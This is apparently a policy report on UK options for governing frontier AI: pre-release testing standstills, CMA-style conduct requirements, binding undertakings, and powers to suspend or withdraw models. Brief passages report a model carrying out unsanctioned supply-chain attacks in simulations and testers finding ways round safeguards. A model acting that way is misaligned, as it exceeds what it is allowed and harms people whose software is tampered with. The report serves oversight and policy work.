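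Acting after release is harder with some kinds of model than with others. The US government got Fable 5 taken offline three days after launch because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once its weights are published, so a standstill is much easier to justify for open-weight models. The committee treats weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap.

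Developers sometimes delay a release when no law requires it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, a decision that probably cost it sales. But according to a peer who raised the matter in June, Anthropic also launched models after AISI had found ways round their safeguards. If so, a bad test result does not always lead to action. A developer that disagrees with the testers can wait until the last day of a standstill and launch the model unchanged, so a standstill needs to be backed by a power to hold the release.

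### What testers can find in the time

AISI's record suggests that a few weeks are enough to find some dangers. Its cyber tests in July took four days. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Comparisons like this are a good use of a standstill because officials can run the existing tests on each new model. AISI has also released a tool that stops a test once its results are precise enough, which should save some time.

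Testers are much less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of. The public will make far more attempts to defeat a safeguard in its first week than a small team can make in a month. AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch, and the US government still ordered the model offline over a claimed weakness. Another 30 days would not solve this. A standstill should be long enough to run the established tests and investigate surprising results, and officials should not present its end as proof that a model is safe.

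### The cost to defenders and other users

Smith argues that Britain needs fast access to foreign models because defenders use them to find software flaws before attackers do. In her example, someone used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. If British hospitals and banks had to wait 45 days for a better model, attackers using other tools would have 45 more days to find the same flaws.

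The American framework partly addresses this problem by giving trusted partners the model before the public. A British standstill could similarly let hospitals, banks and power companies use a model under supervision while testing continues. But the officials who choose the partners could grant early access as a favour. The Center for American Progress warns that a secret process could give one political party early access and leave out its rival. Publishing the selection criteria would reduce that risk. Each extra partner also makes a leak more likely.

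Ordinary users would lose less. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A 15-day delay is about a sixteenth of that time, so British customers would be slightly behind American ones. The delay would matter more to D, because a competitor that launched during those 15 days might take its customers.

### Releasing in other countries first

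D might respond to a British standstill by launching in America on day 30 and in Britain on day 45. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* offers the best evidence on how often companies launch later in Britain than in America. It compares the availability in the EU and the UK of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 with their availability in the US, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

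The figures that Smith quotes, 11% of releases delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK, are based on 68 cases. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Each release counts equally in these figures, however capable the model is. The UK never had to wait for a model that topped a leading capability index, but the EU waited 71 days for the web version of one, Claude 3 Opus.

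The researchers found no delays for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, although Smith writes as if the delays were continuing. They suggest that American national security policy may now be the bigger obstacle. Data protection law caused most of the earlier delays, particularly through its limits on training with personal data. The study ended before the EU could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as Figueiredo (2026) also notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The study therefore cannot show how a company would respond to a safety standstill. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should weigh possible delays when they design AI rules, a fair conclusion from the data.

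An earlier American launch would badly weaken the case for a British standstill. A criminal in another country could use the model to attack a British hospital while the hospital's security staff waited for access to it. If the model were open-weight, anyone in Britain could download it from an American website. The standstill would then protect the British public only if D postponed its launch everywhere, which it is more likely to do for a few days than for several months.

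The total delay also depends on whether the two governments test at the same time. If both get access on day 0, the 30-day American review ends before the 45-day British one, and D can launch everywhere on day 45. If the White House again asked developers to keep their models from AISI until its own review ended, the British tests might not begin until day 30 and would then finish on day 75.

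## Requirements written for a single company

The DMCC Act lets the CMA single out a powerful technology firm and write binding rules, called conduct requirements, for that firm alone, whereas a standstill would make every developer wait for the same period. The CMA has used this power on Google since October 2025 and has proposed rules for Apple. These cases are the first evidence of how long the method takes.

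### How the CMA designates a firm

The CMA can write these rules only for a firm it has designated as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity, such as running a search engine. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity. It must also hold a position of strategic significance, for example because of its size or because many other businesses use its service. The activity must be linked to the UK, for example by having a significant number of UK users. The CMA explains that the firm's turnover must also exceed £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide.

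The CMA can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to think it may be able to designate the firm. It must look at least five years ahead, consult the public on its proposed decision and finish within nine months, though the Act allows extensions in some circumstances. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate.

A designation lasts five years. It does not imply that the firm has done anything wrong, and the CMA does not have to impose any conduct requirements on the firm as a result.

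### What the CMA can require

A conduct requirement must be a proportionate way to pursue at least one of three aims. Fair dealing means the firm treats users fairly and deals with them on reasonable terms. Open choices means users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and its competitors'. Trust and transparency means users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether to use it.

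The requirement must also belong to one of 13 types on a closed list. Five require the firm to act, for example by trading on fair terms or explaining a major change to users before making it. The other eight prohibit conduct such as favouring its own products or using data unfairly.

The CMA must publish each proposal, consult on it and consider the likely benefits to consumers. Its final notice must state the aim, the type of requirement, the reasons and the start date. The CMA can vary the requirement with a revised notice, but it must consult again first.

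The binding text can be short. For its first requirement, the CMA issued a notice and separate interpretative notes, according to its *Publisher CR final decision*. A testing body could likewise state the duty in the notice and explain in the notes what counts as a new version of a model.

### When a firm breaks a requirement

If the CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a conduct investigation, which normally lasts up to six months. The firm can defend itself with the countervailing benefits exemption in section 29 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. It must persuade the CMA that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh any harm to competition, and that users could not get them any other way. The conduct must also be proportionate and leave effective competition in place. If the firm succeeds, the CMA must close the case, and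 the law treats the firm as not having broken the rule.

If the CMA finds a breach, it can make an enforcement order requiring the firm to stop the breach, avoid repeating it or repair the damage. It can also make an interim order during the investigation if necessary to prevent significant damage, protect the public interest or stop the firm from undermining later action. It must normally hear from the firm first, unless the delay would make the order much less effective.

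Interim orders would be very useful for model testing. If D had given no access by day 20 and still planned to launch on day 30, a six-month investigation without an interim order would be pointless.

### The first rules for Google and Apple

The CMA began investigating Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, three days before the deadline (CMA, *Google's general search and search advertising services*). It opened investigations into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms on 23 January and designated both companies on 22 October, the last day allowed. *Apple's mobile platform*, also from the CMA, defines the designated activity as Apple's operating systems, app distribution, and browser and browser engine.

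In January 2026 the CMA proposed a package of requirements for Google search, which handles 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. The first one it imposed protects publishers, meaning anyone who puts content on the web. Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and explain clearly how it uses that content, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA called the resulting right to opt out of AI features in search a world first.

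Two more requirements followed a fortnight later. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) obliges it to provide free tools that let people transfer their search data to other companies they have authorised.

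A fourth proposal, on user choice, is taking longer. The January version would have made choice screens a legal requirement on Android phones and introduced them in the Chrome browser, according to SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK*. These screens ask people to pick a search service. The CMA then revised the proposal and consulted again, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026).

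The CMA wants Apple and Google to let mobile app developers, on fair and reasonable terms, "steer" customers out of an app to buy elsewhere. It has also proposed that Apple give developers fair access to the iPhone's near-field communication (NFC) technology, which enables contactless payments. *UK antitrust regulator wants Apple to open up iPhone NFC access* (Dent, 2026) describes the target as Apple's near-monopoly on such payments.

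| Requirement | Firm | Proposed in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher controls | Google | 28 January | Imposed on 3 June, after 18 weeks |
| Fair ranking | Google | 28 January | Imposed on 17 June, after 20 weeks |
| Data portability | Google | 28 January | Imposed on 17 June, after 20 weeks |
| User choice | Google | 28 January, revised on 23 September | Still under review in late October |
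| Steering | Apple and Google, separately | 30 June | No decision after five months |
| NFC access | Apple | 20 October | No decision by early December |

The CMA took 505 days, almost 17 months, from opening the Google search investigation to imposing its first requirement. Some of that time was avoidable. The Act lets the CMA consult on a designation and on conduct requirements together, but it waited 110 days after designating Google before proposing any requirements. *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, says the CMA acted "after considerable delay". More than a year after designating Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, the CMA had not imposed a requirement on either, although it had accepted promises from both companies on some issues.

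Critics have called the CMA's proposals too weak or too intrusive. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that its first proposals for Google would do little to open distribution channels or give competing search engines important data. According to iClarified's *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation* (2026), Apple objected that the steering proposal was "highly intrusive" and amounted to price regulation.

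Apple has a point about prices, because someone has to decide what a "fair and reasonable" commission is. The CMA's head of digital markets said that fees must be justified by both cost and value, according to Euronext's *UK regulator considers opening Apple Google app stores rival payments*. That standard leaves a lot of room for dispute. A requirement for an AI developer would be easier to enforce if it specified days, model versions and terms of access instead of "reasonable cooperation".

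### Two draft requirements for Developer D

Suppose Parliament gave a testing body a similar power with a different aim, which was to reduce the risk of frontier models causing serious harm to the public. A requirement on access before release might read:

1. D must notify the testing body at least 30 days before it releases a new frontier model in the UK.
2. Within seven days of notification, D must give the testing body access to the version it plans to release and to a copy with reduced safeguards. The access must be at least as good as D's own safety evaluators have.
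3. D must not release the model in the UK until it has provided this access for 21 days.

This draft makes D responsible for its own delays. If D opens access on day 7, it can release the model from day 28, so it can still launch on day 30 as planned. If it waits until day 14, it cannot launch before day 35. Under the earlier timetable, the testers' report would then be ready on day 34, a day before D could launch. Officials could not prolong the wait by working slowly, but if they needed 45 days, they would have to use a separate power to hold the release.

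A second requirement would cover retesting after a material change:

1. D must report any change to a model that the testing body has examined within one working day, and supply the new digital fingerprint.
2. D must give the testing body seven days' access to the changed version before releasing it in the UK if the change involves further training, a new tool, more time to reason or the removal of a safeguard.
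3. D may release an urgent repair to a safeguard immediately if it gives the testing body access on the same day.

If D retrained the model on day 10, the seven days would end well before day 28 and the launch would not move. If D retrained it on day 27, the launch would slip to day 34. At 100 agent runs a day, testers could complete 700 runs in a week. They need about 200 attempts on each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, so they could compare the new version with their earlier results on three hacking tasks, but not repeat the whole programme.

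The second draft could become unworkable after launch. If D retrained its public model every two weeks, the testers would spend half their time testing it. Once the testing body had seen how much routine updates usually changed the results, it could use its power to vary the requirement and exempt them.

The CMA could not impose either draft today. The closest type of requirement on its list makes a firm give users notice and an explanation before making changes that affect them, but the testing body is not a user. Ministers can change the list, but not the three aims, by regulations that Parliament approves. At most, the CMA might be able to make a designated AI company publish its test results so that customers understand what they are buying.

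Parliament would also have to rewrite the countervailing benefits exemption, which weighs benefits to users against harm to competition. D might correctly argue that its model would help hospitals find flaws in their software, but it would struggle to show that it had to skip the tests, because the hospitals would usually get the same benefit three weeks later. The exemption's timing is a bigger problem, because a firm relies on it once an investigation has begun, when the model may already be public. A testing statute should make D apply for an exemption before release.

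### Market power and dangerous capability

The CMA's test for designation would cover the wrong companies because it is based on market power. Market power depends on customers and competitors, whereas the danger of a model depends on what it can do and who can use it. A start-up with 40 employees and almost no sales could build a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. A developer that gives away its weights may earn little from them, however dangerous the model is.

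Even D might fall outside the regime. Its £20 billion turnover is below the worldwide threshold, so it would qualify only if more than £1 billion, or 5% of its sales, came from the UK. The CMA would then have to show that D's market power was entrenched, which is difficult if the leading model changes every few months. Google is already under the regime, but the CMA left out the Gemini assistant when it designated Google's search business.

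A testing statute could keep the designation step but replace the market-power test. The testing body might designate any developer that has built, or is about to build, a model above a published threshold of capability or computing power. This threshold would be easier to apply than a judgement about market power over the next five years, though a developer could dispute the measurements.

### A nine-month process for a fast-moving technology

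If designation took nine months, D could release the model that prompted the investigation and probably its successor too. The 505 days that the CMA needed for Google would be worse. If capabilities doubled every eight months, as AISI found in some areas, a model at the end of that period could be about four times as capable as one at the start.

But the CMA designates a company, not a product, so a requirement that D give access before each release would apply to every new frontier model for the rest of the five years without another investigation or notice. The long wait would therefore matter most at the start of the regime and whenever a new developer appeared. A duty on all frontier developers from the beginning would cover that gap while officials worked on the tailored rules.

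A simpler test would also allow a shorter deadline, perhaps eight weeks. Parliament should not copy the rule that a missed deadline counts as a decision not to designate, because an understaffed testing body could then fail to designate a dangerous developer simply by running out of time. Parliament could instead keep the general duty in force until officials decided.

### Unequal treatment and the case for tailoring

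Developers would complain if the rules bound them but not their competitors. Companies have already made similar arguments in response to the CMA's mobile work. Financial Services Firm B (2025), an anonymous respondent to the CMA, complained about Apple's restrictions but wanted any NFC rule to cover Google too, to create a "level playing field". According to PYMNTS, Apple has protested that the CMA's wider plans would force it to give away technology "for free to foreign competitors".

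The CMA's response has been reasonably consistent. It proposed steering rules for both companies because both restrict steering, and an NFC rule only for Apple, whose restrictions on the chip prompted the complaints. A testing body could defend different treatment in the same way if it published the reason for each difference. It would find it harder to defend making D wait 21 days while a competitor with an equally capable model could launch immediately only because officials had not finished the competitor's paperwork.

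The companies' nationality would make the dispute more political. Google and Apple are American, as is Microsoft, which the CMA proposed in October 2026 to designate for its business software. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Most designated AI developers would probably be American too, and the US government could reasonably ask why a Chinese company's open-weight model was available in Britain without the same tests. A capability threshold that applied regardless of nationality would answer the legal complaint but would not make the rules easier to enforce abroad.

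Tailoring is still attractive because frontier developers are few and work very differently. A company that runs models on its own servers may change them every week, so the retesting rule matters most for it. An open-weight developer's requirement should include a pre-publication test of how easily someone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its best model for internal research needs a rule triggered by that use. One general rule covering all of this would be long, and most of it would be irrelevant to any particular company.

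The publisher requirement shows the advantage in practice. Parliament passed the DMCC Act in May 2024, and two years later the CMA used it to write a detailed rule on AI features in Google search without a new Act. While considering other people's responses, the CMA also discussed with Google how the company planned to build the controls. Such talks can prevent a technically impossible rule, but they also let the company bargain over its own obligations. That risk would be especially high for a testing body, because D's engineers would know far more than the body's officials about what the model needed. Parliament should therefore set minimum terms of access that no tailored requirement could reduce.

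## Voluntary commitments turned into binding undertakings

A company that expects a regulator to impose a rule may prefer to propose its own. In several fields of British law, it can do so by offering an undertaking, a promise that becomes legally enforceable once an authority accepts it under statute. Frontier developers have made many safety promises, including some to the British government, but none of the published ones is enforceable in this way.

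### When a company breaks its promise

If Developer D promises AISI 21 days' access to its next model and then launches the model without giving any, AISI's options depend on the form of the promise.

| Form of promise | What can happen to D |
|---|---|
| Public pledge | AISI and ministers can criticise D |
| Memorandum of understanding | The government can complain to D's managers or end the partnership |
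| Contract | The government can sue for its losses, or ask a court to order access or stop the launch |
| Statutory undertaking | The authority can seek a court order and, under most of the statutes below, fine D |

A contract would be of limited help in securing access to models. Courts normally award compensation for financial loss, and AISI loses hardly any money when it cannot test a model. The contract could set a sum payable for a breach, but the developer would have to agree to it. A judge could order the developer to give access, but judges have discretion over such orders, and the government would need one within days.

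### The Seoul pledges

By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had promised pre-release access at Bletchley had not yet given it to AISI, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The next month, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

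The companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This is a public pledge, because no authority accepted it under a statute.

The companies' strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and its approach "may evolve" as long as it explains the change publicly. None promised to give AISI access. They agreed to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where each is headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States.

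Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on managing severe risks, by the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks and six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The same six still had not published one in December 2025, when METR noted that IBM and Samsung had published only related documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as having failed to keep the promise, for a total of eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then.

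Outsiders also struggle to check the frameworks that do exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria. The frameworks scored low, and their wording was often too vague to show whether a company had kept its commitments.

Anthropic's framework shows how easily a company can change a pledge. Since 2023, the company had implied that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic (2026) added that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. The change was probably consistent with the Seoul text, because Anthropic explained it publicly. Williams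 and Freund think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They are probably right, but a testing body could not plan around a policy the company can change any more than around such a promise.

### The government's agreements with three developers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. All three contain the words "voluntary, not legally binding", so they belong in the second row of the table.

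In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue their research collaboration through AISI, but Anthropic does not promise access before release. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is also tentative, providing that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. OpenAI described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore".

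Google DeepMind promised more in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months. The company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the text does not define "priority" or specify whether access must come before release. A separate research agreement, announced in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, covers shared data and joint publications but adds no right to test.

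The parties have carried out some of what they agreed. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, which follows from the memorandum's section on public services. The companies' commitments on testing are so limited that they could hardly breach them. Anthropic did not breach its memorandum when it withheld a model from AISI in September 2026. A similar refusal by Google DeepMind would be harder to reconcile with its promise of "priority technical access", but DSIT could do no more than complain.

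The government could ask for more when it buys AI, by making access for AISI a term of the contract. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, however, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it bids for work. This protects fair competition between suppliers but gives up some leverage. A contract term would also cover only developers that wanted the government's business, and D might prefer to lose the sale.

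### How statutory undertakings work

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, companies have five working days to offer undertakings, such as selling part of the business, if the CMA concludes after a first investigation that their merger could substantially reduce competition. Offering undertakings can let them avoid a longer second investigation. The deadline for the CMA to accept final terms is normally 50 working days after its decision on the first investigation, and it must consult on the proposed text for at least 15 days. If a company later breaks an undertaking, the CMA can go to court, impose a fine or replace the undertaking with an order. Anyone who loses money because of the breach can sue.

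When the CMA accepts commitments under the Competition Act 1998, it must normally stop investigating, without finding that the firm broke the law. It can reopen the case if circumstances change materially, if it suspects the firm has breached the commitments or if the firm gave it misleading information.

Google gave the CMA a commitment of this kind that closely resembles a standstill. In February 2022 the CMA accepted Google's commitments about its plan to remove third-party cookies from the Chrome browser. These cookies let advertisers follow people between websites. Google had to notify the CMA before removing the cookies and then wait at least 60 days, which the CMA could extend to 120. An independent trustee monitored compliance. The CMA released Google from the commitments in October 2025, after Google abandoned the plan.

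The DMCC Act lets the CMA accept binding commitments in two situations: while it investigates a suspected breach of a conduct requirement, and while it considers a pro-competition intervention, which is a broader power to remedy a competition problem. A firm that breaks a commitment without a reasonable excuse risks a fine.

A financial firm can ask its regulator to place a requirement on its permission to do business. For example, a bank might agree to take no new customers until it has fixed its money-laundering checks. Lawyers call this a voluntary requirement, although the regulator has often suggested it. Breaching it exposes the bank to the same sanctions as breaching a requirement the regulator imposed. If the bank declines to apply, the regulator can impose the requirement anyway, and can do so immediately if the matter is urgent.

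### The app store commitments of 2026

In February 2026 the CMA published promises from Apple and Google to review and rank apps fairly and not to misuse app developers' data. Apple also promised a fair process for developers who want access to iPhone features. Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) sets a target of deciding 90% of app submissions within 24 hours, but leaves Apple full discretion over whether to build any feature a developer requests.

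Most of the 53 respondents to the consultation wanted conduct requirements instead, according to the CMA. In response to the consultation, Apple widened its safeguards for developers' data, Google agreed to publish how long its reviews take, and both companies added assurances that they would not retaliate against developers who complain. The commitments took effect on 1 April.

Apple's commitments are not legally binding. The CMA confirmed that they did not arise from either of the situations in which the DMCC Act provides for binding commitments, and acknowledged that their main drawback was a "lack of direct enforcement". If Apple broke one, the CMA would have to consult on a conduct requirement and impose it, and could fine Apple only if Apple then broke that requirement. The CMA expects to be able to move quickly because the commitments and Apple's reports would give it much of the evidence.

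Apple could lawfully break its commitments, but the CMA has legal powers to monitor whether it keeps them. The CMA can send Apple an information notice or order a skilled person review, and a false answer to a notice can lead to a penalty.

A critic quoted by Computer Weekly complained that the measures "largely codify what the companies already say they do". The CMA accepts that this was part of the aim but believes some terms go further. The companies' first half-yearly reports were due by 30 September, and the CMA promised its initial assessment before the end of the year. It had not listed one on its Apple case page by 5 December.

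### A draft undertaking for Developer D

If Parliament let a testing body accept undertakings, D's might read:

1. Scope: D will not release a new frontier model in the UK until the testing body has had 21 days' access to the release version and to a copy with reduced safeguards. After a material change, D will give seven days' access to the new version before releasing it.
2. Duration: The undertaking binds every company in D's group for two years from acceptance, or until an equivalent statutory duty begins, if that is sooner.
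3. Monitoring: A director of D will certify compliance before each release. D will report any breach within one working day and pay for a yearly check by a reviewer whom the testing body chooses.
4. Variation: D can propose changes, with reasons, and the testing body will reply within ten working days. The existing terms apply unless it agrees in writing.
5. Release: The testing body can release D early if D stops developing frontier models or the undertaking no longer serves a purpose. D cannot withdraw by itself.

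The scope clause requires D to give AISI the model only if D wants to sell it in Britain. If the US government ordered D to keep a model from AISI, D could obey both governments by postponing its British launch, though British customers would go without the model in the meantime.

The yearly check is based on a proposal in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that outsiders should assess whether developers follow their own policies. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. If the testing body chose D's reviewer, D would be less likely to get a lenient one.

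The Seoul signatories can rewrite their promises, but the variation and release clauses prevent D from doing so. Apple's commitments contain no end date and no clause on variation or release, so it is unclear when Apple could drop them. Merger law addresses this by requiring the CMA to keep undertakings under review and consider whether changed circumstances justify altering or ending them.

### Undertakings as a quick bridge to full powers

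Undertakings are attractive mainly because they are fast. Apple and Google's app store commitments took effect 50 days after the CMA published them, whereas the CMA's first three requirements for Google search took 18 to 20 weeks from proposal to decision. But the commitments were not binding and mostly covered existing practice. The CMA had also first spent nine months designating both companies, which gave it the power to impose requirements if they refused to make commitments.

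Binding commitments have taken longer. The CMA accepted Google's commitments on cookies 13 months after opening its investigation. In April 2023 it consulted on Google's offer to let app developers use other payment systems. The law firm Linklaters describes a long "limbo" in which the CMA repeatedly extended the timetable. The CMA rejected the offer in August 2024.

Even a willing D could not finish the process in 30 days. If the testing body consulted for 15 days and accepted the undertaking on day 20, the 21 days of access would end on day 41, unless D had given the testers access during the negotiations.

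AISI has no statutory power to accept undertakings, so Parliament would have to create one. A short bill could do this, but the power would achieve little on its own. Merging companies offer undertakings to avoid a second investigation, and a bank applies for a requirement because its regulator can impose one anyway. D faces no such threat. It might sign to improve its reputation or discourage tougher legislation, but it would have an incentive to offer as little as possible.

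Parliament could pass the full powers with a later start date, perhaps 12 months away, and let the testing body accept undertakings in the meantime. D would then negotiate knowing what would happen if the talks failed. The undertaking would cover the period before the Act took effect, but could not replace the Act.

Some promises would suit this method better than others. The CMA is unlikely to accept commitments that are hard to monitor or easy to circumvent. A promise of access before release is fairly easy to monitor and hard to circumvent, because testers know whether their connection works and a digital fingerprint shows whether D released the version they tested. A promise about models that D uses only internally is hard to monitor and easy to circumvent, since officials might not know that a model exists.

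### Private bargaining, weak terms and refusals

Companies negotiate undertakings largely in private, with officials who may want a quick result. The app store consultation shows that publishing a draft can improve it. A testing body could publish its drafts with security details removed, then publish the final text so that competitors and MPs could see what D had agreed to.

Google's payments offer shows how weak the terms can be. Google would have cut its commission by 3% or 4% when an app used another payment system. Respondents objected that this would not cover the cost of the alternative, and that Google's warning screens would put customers off. The CMA was able to reject the offer because it was about to gain its DMCC Act powers. A testing body with no other power might have accepted it. Under the Competition Act, an investigation normally ends once the CMA accepts commitments. A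 testing body should not be bound by that rule, and should keep its powers to demand information and hold a release.

A developer that refuses to sign also puts those that do at a disadvantage. Anthropic cited this problem when it dropped its pause commitment, and Williams and Freund point out that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pressing for stronger regulation.

The best way to deal with a developer that declines to volunteer for a requirement is to impose it, as the financial regulators already do with firms. A testing statute could give each developer four weeks to agree an undertaking, then apply standard terms at least as strict to any that had not. This would work on a developer with British customers to lose, but a foreign company that publishes its model weights for free and sells nothing in Britain could ignore both the request for an undertaking and the standard terms.

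## Powers to restrict or withdraw a model already in use

A model can pass its tests and still prove dangerous once millions of people use it, because users may find a way round its safeguards that the testers missed or connect it to tools that the testers didn't try. No British statute lets AISI order a developer to limit such a model or take it off the market. But regulators of workplaces, consumer goods, investments and websites can intervene after a product has reached the public.

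### From a warning to a block

Officials could respond in six ways, depending on the danger. A warning tells users what is wrong. A limit on features or users might switch off a model's web access, or restrict its hacking tools to vetted security staff. A suspension takes the model offline until the developer fixes a problem, and a withdrawal ends its supply. A recall is an attempt to retrieve copies that customers already hold. If the developer will not cooperate, officials can have other companies, such as app stores and internet providers, block access to the model.

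| Measure | Closest UK power | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Requirement to warn, under product safety law | Trading standards officers or ministers | Reasonable grounds to believe a product is dangerous to some people |
| Feature or user limit | Product intervention rule | Financial Conduct Authority | A judgement that the rule is needed to protect consumers or competition |
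| Suspension | Prohibition notice | Safety inspector | An opinion that an activity risks serious personal injury |
| Suspension | Suspension notice, under product safety law | Trading standards officers or ministers | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of safety rules |
| Withdrawal | Withdrawal notice, under product safety law | Trading standards officers or ministers | Reasonable grounds to believe the product is dangerous |
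| Recall | Recall notice, under product safety law | Trading standards officers or ministers | The same belief, and normally proof that milder steps are not enough |
| Blocking by third parties | Orders under the OSA | A court, at Ofcom's request | Normally a continuing breach, and an order that is proportionate |

An inspector can stop a machine based on a professional opinion, but Ofcom needs a court order to have a website blocked. The difference makes sense because a blocking order forces companies that have done nothing wrong to act against someone else.

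### Prohibition notices

Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity that involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector can do this even if nobody has been hurt and the recipient has not broken the law. The notice must identify the source of the risk. It can take effect immediately, and it lasts until the recipient has dealt with the problem.

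This approach suits an urgent suspension because it is fast and gives the company a way to get the suspension lifted. A notice to Developer D might identify one method of defeating a safeguard and allow D to restore the model once that method no longer worked. D would know what to fix, and officials could not keep adding unrelated conditions.

The trigger for the notice is too narrow, though. A safety inspector could probably stop a factory from letting an AI model steer a robot arm that kept swinging towards workers. It would be much harder to use the notice against D for selling a model that helps criminals steal from bank accounts, because the harm is financial. Even if the criminals attacked a hospital and patients suffered, D could argue that the attackers, not D, carried on the dangerous activity. A testing statute would need to cover serious harm to the public, including harm that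 other people cause with the model.

### Suspension, withdrawal and recall of products

The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 cover most consumer goods in Great Britain that have no safety rules of their own. The authorities can serve a suspension notice, which bans supply for as long as they need to organise safety checks. If they have reasonable grounds to believe the product is dangerous, they can serve a withdrawal notice, which bans further supply.

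A recall notice goes further by requiring the company to try to get the product back from consumers. The authorities can normally issue one only if the company's own efforts and milder notices are not enough. They must also give seven days' warning, unless the risk is serious and urgent.

The threat of a recall notice can be enough to make a company recall a product. In June 2019 the government told Whirlpool that it intended to serve a notice for tumble dryers that could catch fire, up to 500,000 of which were still in British homes. Whirlpool began its own recall the following month. But the company had known about the fault since 2015, and the authorities had allowed the dangerous dryers to stay in use for years while they relied on voluntary repairs.

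It is doubtful whether these rules cover a chatbot, which is a service people use over the internet rather than an item they take home. Temporary suspension for testing would still work well for AI models. If an outside researcher reported an alarming weakness in D's model, the testing body could suspend the affected feature for a week while it tried to reproduce the result. A recall would work badly because, although a business could delete the copy of the model on its own servers, officials would have to take its word that no other copy existed.

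### Product intervention rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can make rules under section 137D of FSMA that ban or restrict the sale of an investment. The rules apply to every authorised firm, so the FCA does not have to show that any firm has misbehaved. It normally has to consult first, but it can skip consultation for a temporary rule, which can last up to 12 months.

In January 2020 the FCA used a temporary rule to ban firms from mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds, which are high-risk loans to companies, to ordinary investors. Firms could still offer them to wealthy or experienced investors. London Capital & Finance, which had sold these mini-bonds to thousands of people, had collapsed in January 2019. The FCA made the ban permanent in January 2021.

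A similar AI rule could restrict a capability instead of a company. The testing body might allow only verified security professionals to use any model that can break into computer networks without human help. D could not complain that a competitor with an equally capable model was free to sell it to everyone. Hospitals could keep their defensive tools, but criminals would try to pass the identity checks.

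The mini-bond ban also shows that a regulator with the power to act quickly may still act late. The ban began almost a year after the collapse, too late to help people who had already lost their savings. The FCA had to recognise that a whole type of product was a problem before it could write a rule. A testing body would face the same delay with a new kind of misuse, so it would need suspension notices for the first few days.

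### Court orders against payment firms and internet providers

Ofcom can ask a court to cut off an online service that breaks the OSA. Under section 144, a service restriction order requires companies that support the service, such as payment firms and advertising networks, to stop dealing with it. Under section 146, an access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to make the service harder to reach. This second order is available only if a service restriction order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm.

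Ofcom must generally point to both a continuing breach and a further factor, such as an unpaid fine, a decision the company has ignored, or a risk serious enough to justify going straight to court. Sections 145 and 147 allow interim orders if a breach is likely and the harm is too serious to wait for a full investigation. Section 148 lets Ofcom continue its other enforcement action at the same time.

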